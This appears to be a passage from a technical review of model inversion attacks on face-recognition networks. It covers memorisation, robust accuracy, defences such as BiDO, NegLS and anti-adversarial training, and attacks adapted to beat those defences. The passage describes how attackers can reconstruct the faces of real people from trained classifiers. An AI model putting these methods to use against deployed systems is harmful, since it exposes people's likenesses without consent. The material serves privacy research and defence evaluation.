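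The language model may reject too many generated faces, though it recognised 94% of matching pairs of real photographs. A control experiment also casts doubt on attack accuracy, the usual score. In an attack on a ResNet-18, the second classifier assigned 89% of the rejected reconstructions to the target person, but only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers to a randomly chosen target. Ho and colleagues conclude that many rejected reconstructions are adversarial examples in reverse, meaning that they don't look like the target person but networks trained on the same task classify them as that person. Attack accuracy is therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for estimating how many faces a human would recognise, though even the comparisons can be misleading.

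### Robust and non-robust features

The distinction between robust and non-robust features helps to explain why some networks are easier to invert. Ilyas and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

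$$\mathbf{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, a condition that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also writes out:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label but has no positive correlation left under attack. Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and an attack can lower one correlation to 0.4 and the other to −0.9. Both features predict the label equally well on new images that haven't been attacked, but an attacker can make the second indicate the wrong label.

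Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can classify images using patterns that people don't notice. They slightly altered images so that a network assigned them to a different class, then trained a new network on the altered images with that class as the label. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified ordinary test images well, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts.

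However, low robust accuracy doesn't prove that a network relies on these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network's weights instead.

An inversion attack can make a network that relies on non-robust features highly confident by adding an imperceptible pattern to any face. But a network that relies on robust features is highly confident only when the visible features are right, so the attack has to find them.

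### Memorised labels and missing pixels

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) challenges the common view that networks leak their training images because they retain too much information about them. It presents three experiments on face recognition.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence between images and a network's internal values. The BiDO defence penalises HSIC during training. With one setting of the penalty, HSIC fell from about 72 to below 10 in three of a ResNet-152's four main blocks, yet the PPA inversion attack still had an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 88.2% without a defence. Other defences reduced attack accuracy to below 20% and left HSIC almost unchanged. These results are good evidence against HSIC as a predictor of vulnerability to inversion. They have little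 bearing on memorisation, because HSIC measures how internal values vary with the input, not how the network would change if one photograph were missing from the training data.

In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the FaceScrub labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. The table shows the results for a ResNet-152. The average memorisation score comes from Feldman's identity. The last column gives the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the attacked class, measured with FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. A smaller distance means a closer likeness.

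| Labels | Training / test accuracy (%) | Average memorisation score | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0 / 95.8 | 0.04 | 0.768 |
| Shuffled | 99.6 / 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.249 |

The attacker recovered recognisable faces from the network with an average memorisation score of 0.04, but almost nothing from the network that had memorised nearly every label. The distances were almost the same with a ResNet-18.

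The third experiment removed most of each image before training. Torp and colleagues multiplied every pixel position by a learned weight and penalised the weights until most reached zero. They then trained a new ResNet-152 on the remaining 2.2% of positions, about 1,100 of 50,176 pixels. The network reached 91.0% test accuracy, and PPA had an attack accuracy of 59.2% against it. PPA's attack accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.4%, against an undefended network with early stopping and 91.7% test accuracy.

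The hidden pixels had no effect on the final network, so it cannot have stored them. Under some theoretical privacy guarantees, those pixels would count as perfectly safe, but these guarantees cover only unbiased estimates, and an attacker with a face generator can use biased ones. The visible pixels evidently contain enough information about a face for the generator to fill in the rest. The experiment shows that inversion can recover pixels that the network has not stored, but not that the network depended little on its training photographs, since 1,100 pixels were enough to identify most people.

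### Leakage and robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues then measured robust accuracy for three defences that aim to reduce retained information. MID limits the information that passes to the last layer, BiDO penalises HSIC, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private photographs. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was close to zero for every network, so they measured it at much smaller budgets. The table shows the results for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

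| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 (%) | Attack accuracy of PPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 77.0 | 39.1 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 19.0 |

They fitted a regression to 18 networks, covering these defences, two datasets and two architectures:

$$\log\frac{\ell}{1-\ell} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 r_{0.0025} + \beta_3 r_{0.0005} + \beta_4 r_{0.00001},$$

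where $\ell$ is the expected attack accuracy, $a$ is clean accuracy and $r_\epsilon$ is robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95 (an ordinary linear regression gave an adjusted R² of 0.93). Clean accuracy added almost nothing once the regression included robust accuracy.

The relationship is less certain than these figures suggest. The regression estimates five coefficients from only 18 networks. For a newer attack, IF-GMI, the appendix gives values of only 0.84 and 0.63, although the main text says the fit is about equally close for both attacks. All three budgets are smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel value. None of these networks is robust in the usual sense, so the regression compares networks that are all extremely vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, to different degrees.

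### Anti-adversarial training

To test for a causal effect, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Their method, anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), alters a photograph of one person until the network recognises a randomly chosen other person, $y'$, then trains the network to give that answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y'\big) \Big], \qquad y' \ne y .$$

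PGD-AT would keep the original label $y$ on the altered image. Here the visible face indicates one person and the tiny alteration indicates another, so the second term rewards the network for using non-robust features. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered photographs.

Ten ResNet-152s were trained on FaceScrub, with five randomly assigned to AT-AT with $\lambda = 0.04$ and five to standard training. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% against the standard networks and 6.5% against the AT-AT networks. In the main experiments, an AT-AT network had 93.9% clean accuracy, about two points below the undefended one. But its robust accuracy was 11.9% at a perturbation budget of 0.00001, a change far too small for an ordinary image file to record, while the undefended network still reached 96.0%.

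Random assignment shows that the extra term caused the drop, but not how. AT-AT may remove visible information about faces from the network. It may also surround every face with decoys, which are slightly altered images that the network confidently assigns to someone else. An attack that follows the network's confidence would then stop at a decoy, even if the network still held information that a better attack could use. The network still recognises most people in new photographs, so it must retain some information about them.

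### Attacks adapted to the defence

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer applied the published regression to defences and training methods it had not covered, and the pseudo-R² fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Adversarially trained networks leaked far less than their robustness predicted, and newer defences such as NegLS and MIDRE appeared to give privacy without the expected loss of robustness.

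The researchers suspected that the standard attack was failing for reasons unrelated to privacy. They made its learning rate ten times larger and replaced its loss with cross-entropy, either in its ordinary form or with negative label smoothing. The smoothed version sets the target probability of the chosen class slightly above 1. With $C$ classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the gradient with respect to that class's output is

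$$p - 1.05 + \frac{0.05}{C},$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence. Ordinary cross-entropy gives $p - 1$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. The smoothed gradient stays near −0.05, so the attack can continue to improve the face after the network is almost certain.

An adversarially trained version of the second classifier also scored the same reconstructions. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub. The "adapted" columns show the best result among the standard attack and the two new versions.

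| Training of target network | Standard classifier: standard / adapted attack (%) | Robust classifier: standard / adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 76.4 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 / 45.9 | 13.1 / 33.8 |
| NegLS | 10.5 / 69.2 | 6.9 / 47.6 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 / 70.4 | 34.3 / 55.2 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 / 87.3 | 23.2 / 65.5 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 0.01 | 67.6 / 84.2 | 93.4 / 97.0 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 0.031 | 43.0 / 63.2 | 90.1 / 96.0 |
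| AT-AT | 5.8 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 4.2 |

For the newer defences, changing the attack mattered most. NegLS makes a network overconfident, which weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows. Its developers had tried cross-entropy and a higher learning rate separately, but not together. Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger for the attack to find instead of a face, and MIDRE erases random parts of the training images. All three leaked much more on FaceScrub under the adapted attack. The increases were smaller on CelebA, where attack accuracy for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

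AT-AT resisted both changes. This is some evidence against the decoy explanation, since the same changes defeated Trap-MID's decoys. However, neither change was tailored to AT-AT, and an attack that smooths out very small alterations might do better.

### Whether adversarial training leaks more

For PGD-AT, changing the classifier used to score the reconstructions increased attack accuracy more than adapting the attack did. At a budget of 0.031, adapting the attack raised accuracy from 43.0% to 63.2%, while rescoring the original reconstructions with the robust classifier raised it to 90.1%. Smith and colleagues suggest that the standard classifier misses visible facial structure in these images.

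But the robust classifier may be biased in the other direction. Under the standard attack, each classifier gives higher scores to whichever networks were trained more like itself, undefended or PGD-AT. Ho and colleagues' finding that false matches transfer between similarly trained networks could explain both results. FaceNet distance doesn't clearly support the robust classifier either. With the adapted attack, the distance was 0.712 for the undefended network and 0.758 and 0.829 for the two PGD-AT networks, so the undefended network was the most exposed by this measure. Human judges, or a multimodal model like the one Ho and colleagues used, would be a better test.

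A plausible reason for robust networks to leak more is that their gradients point more closely towards images that the generator can produce, which are the only images the attack can move towards. Smith and colleagues measured this with the cosine between the gradient and the closest direction available to the attack. The average was 0.14 for the undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152 and about 0.4 for the PGD-AT networks. Across all networks, however, the cosine predicted leakage poorly. Trap-MID had a cosine of 0.01 and still leaked heavily under the adapted attack.

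Robust accuracy was a better predictor. The researchers refitted the regression to 16 networks that used either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, then tested it on 32 others. The pseudo-R² was 0.60 with the standard attack and classifier, and 0.74 with the adapted attack and the robust classifier. Much of the improvement on the earlier 0.32 therefore came from refitting. Changing the attack and classifier also helped, reducing the typical prediction error from 28 to 16 percentage points. The trade-off seems to extend beyond the original three defences, but with a looser fit than the first regression suggested.

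### Reconstruction without memorisation

The network with shuffled labels is the clearest example of one privacy risk occurring without the other. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels and used the gap attack for membership inference would be right more than 99% of the time, but PPA recovered no close likeness from this network. The ordinary network reveals what people look like, even though few of its answers depend on any one photograph.

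One objection is that a failed attack doesn't prove privacy. The October study supports this objection, since changing the loss and learning rate raised attack accuracy against NegLS from 10.5% to 69.2%. The published experiments did not include the adapted attacks on networks with shuffled labels. An attack designed to recover individual photographs might also succeed where one designed to recover a class fails.

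A more basic objection is that each shuffled label covers photographs of many unrelated people, so there is no single representative face for the attack to recover. Torp and colleagues note that attack accuracy is not well defined in this setting. FaceNet distance partly avoids the problem if it uses the shuffled classes, because a likeness to any one photograph under the label would count. Even then, the attack searches for whatever image gives the highest confidence, and nothing guides it towards a particular memorised photograph. The result shows that memorising labels is not sufficient for this kind of reconstruction, but memorised photographs may still be recoverable.

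A fairer test would keep the true labels and vary how much the network depends on particular photographs. Researchers could train networks with and without one unusual photograph of a person, then check whether including it makes the reconstruction look more like it. If a person has only one training photograph, recovering their class would come close to recovering that photograph, so exposing one could also expose the other.

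These results also limit what can be inferred from the memorisation score about the privacy of robust networks. PGD-AT raises the score mainly by lowering test accuracy, whereas any increase in reconstruction would come from the network's reliance on visible features. Better generalisation should lower the score but could leave the risk of reconstruction unchanged, because a network that recognises a person in new photographs has to retain something about that person's face.
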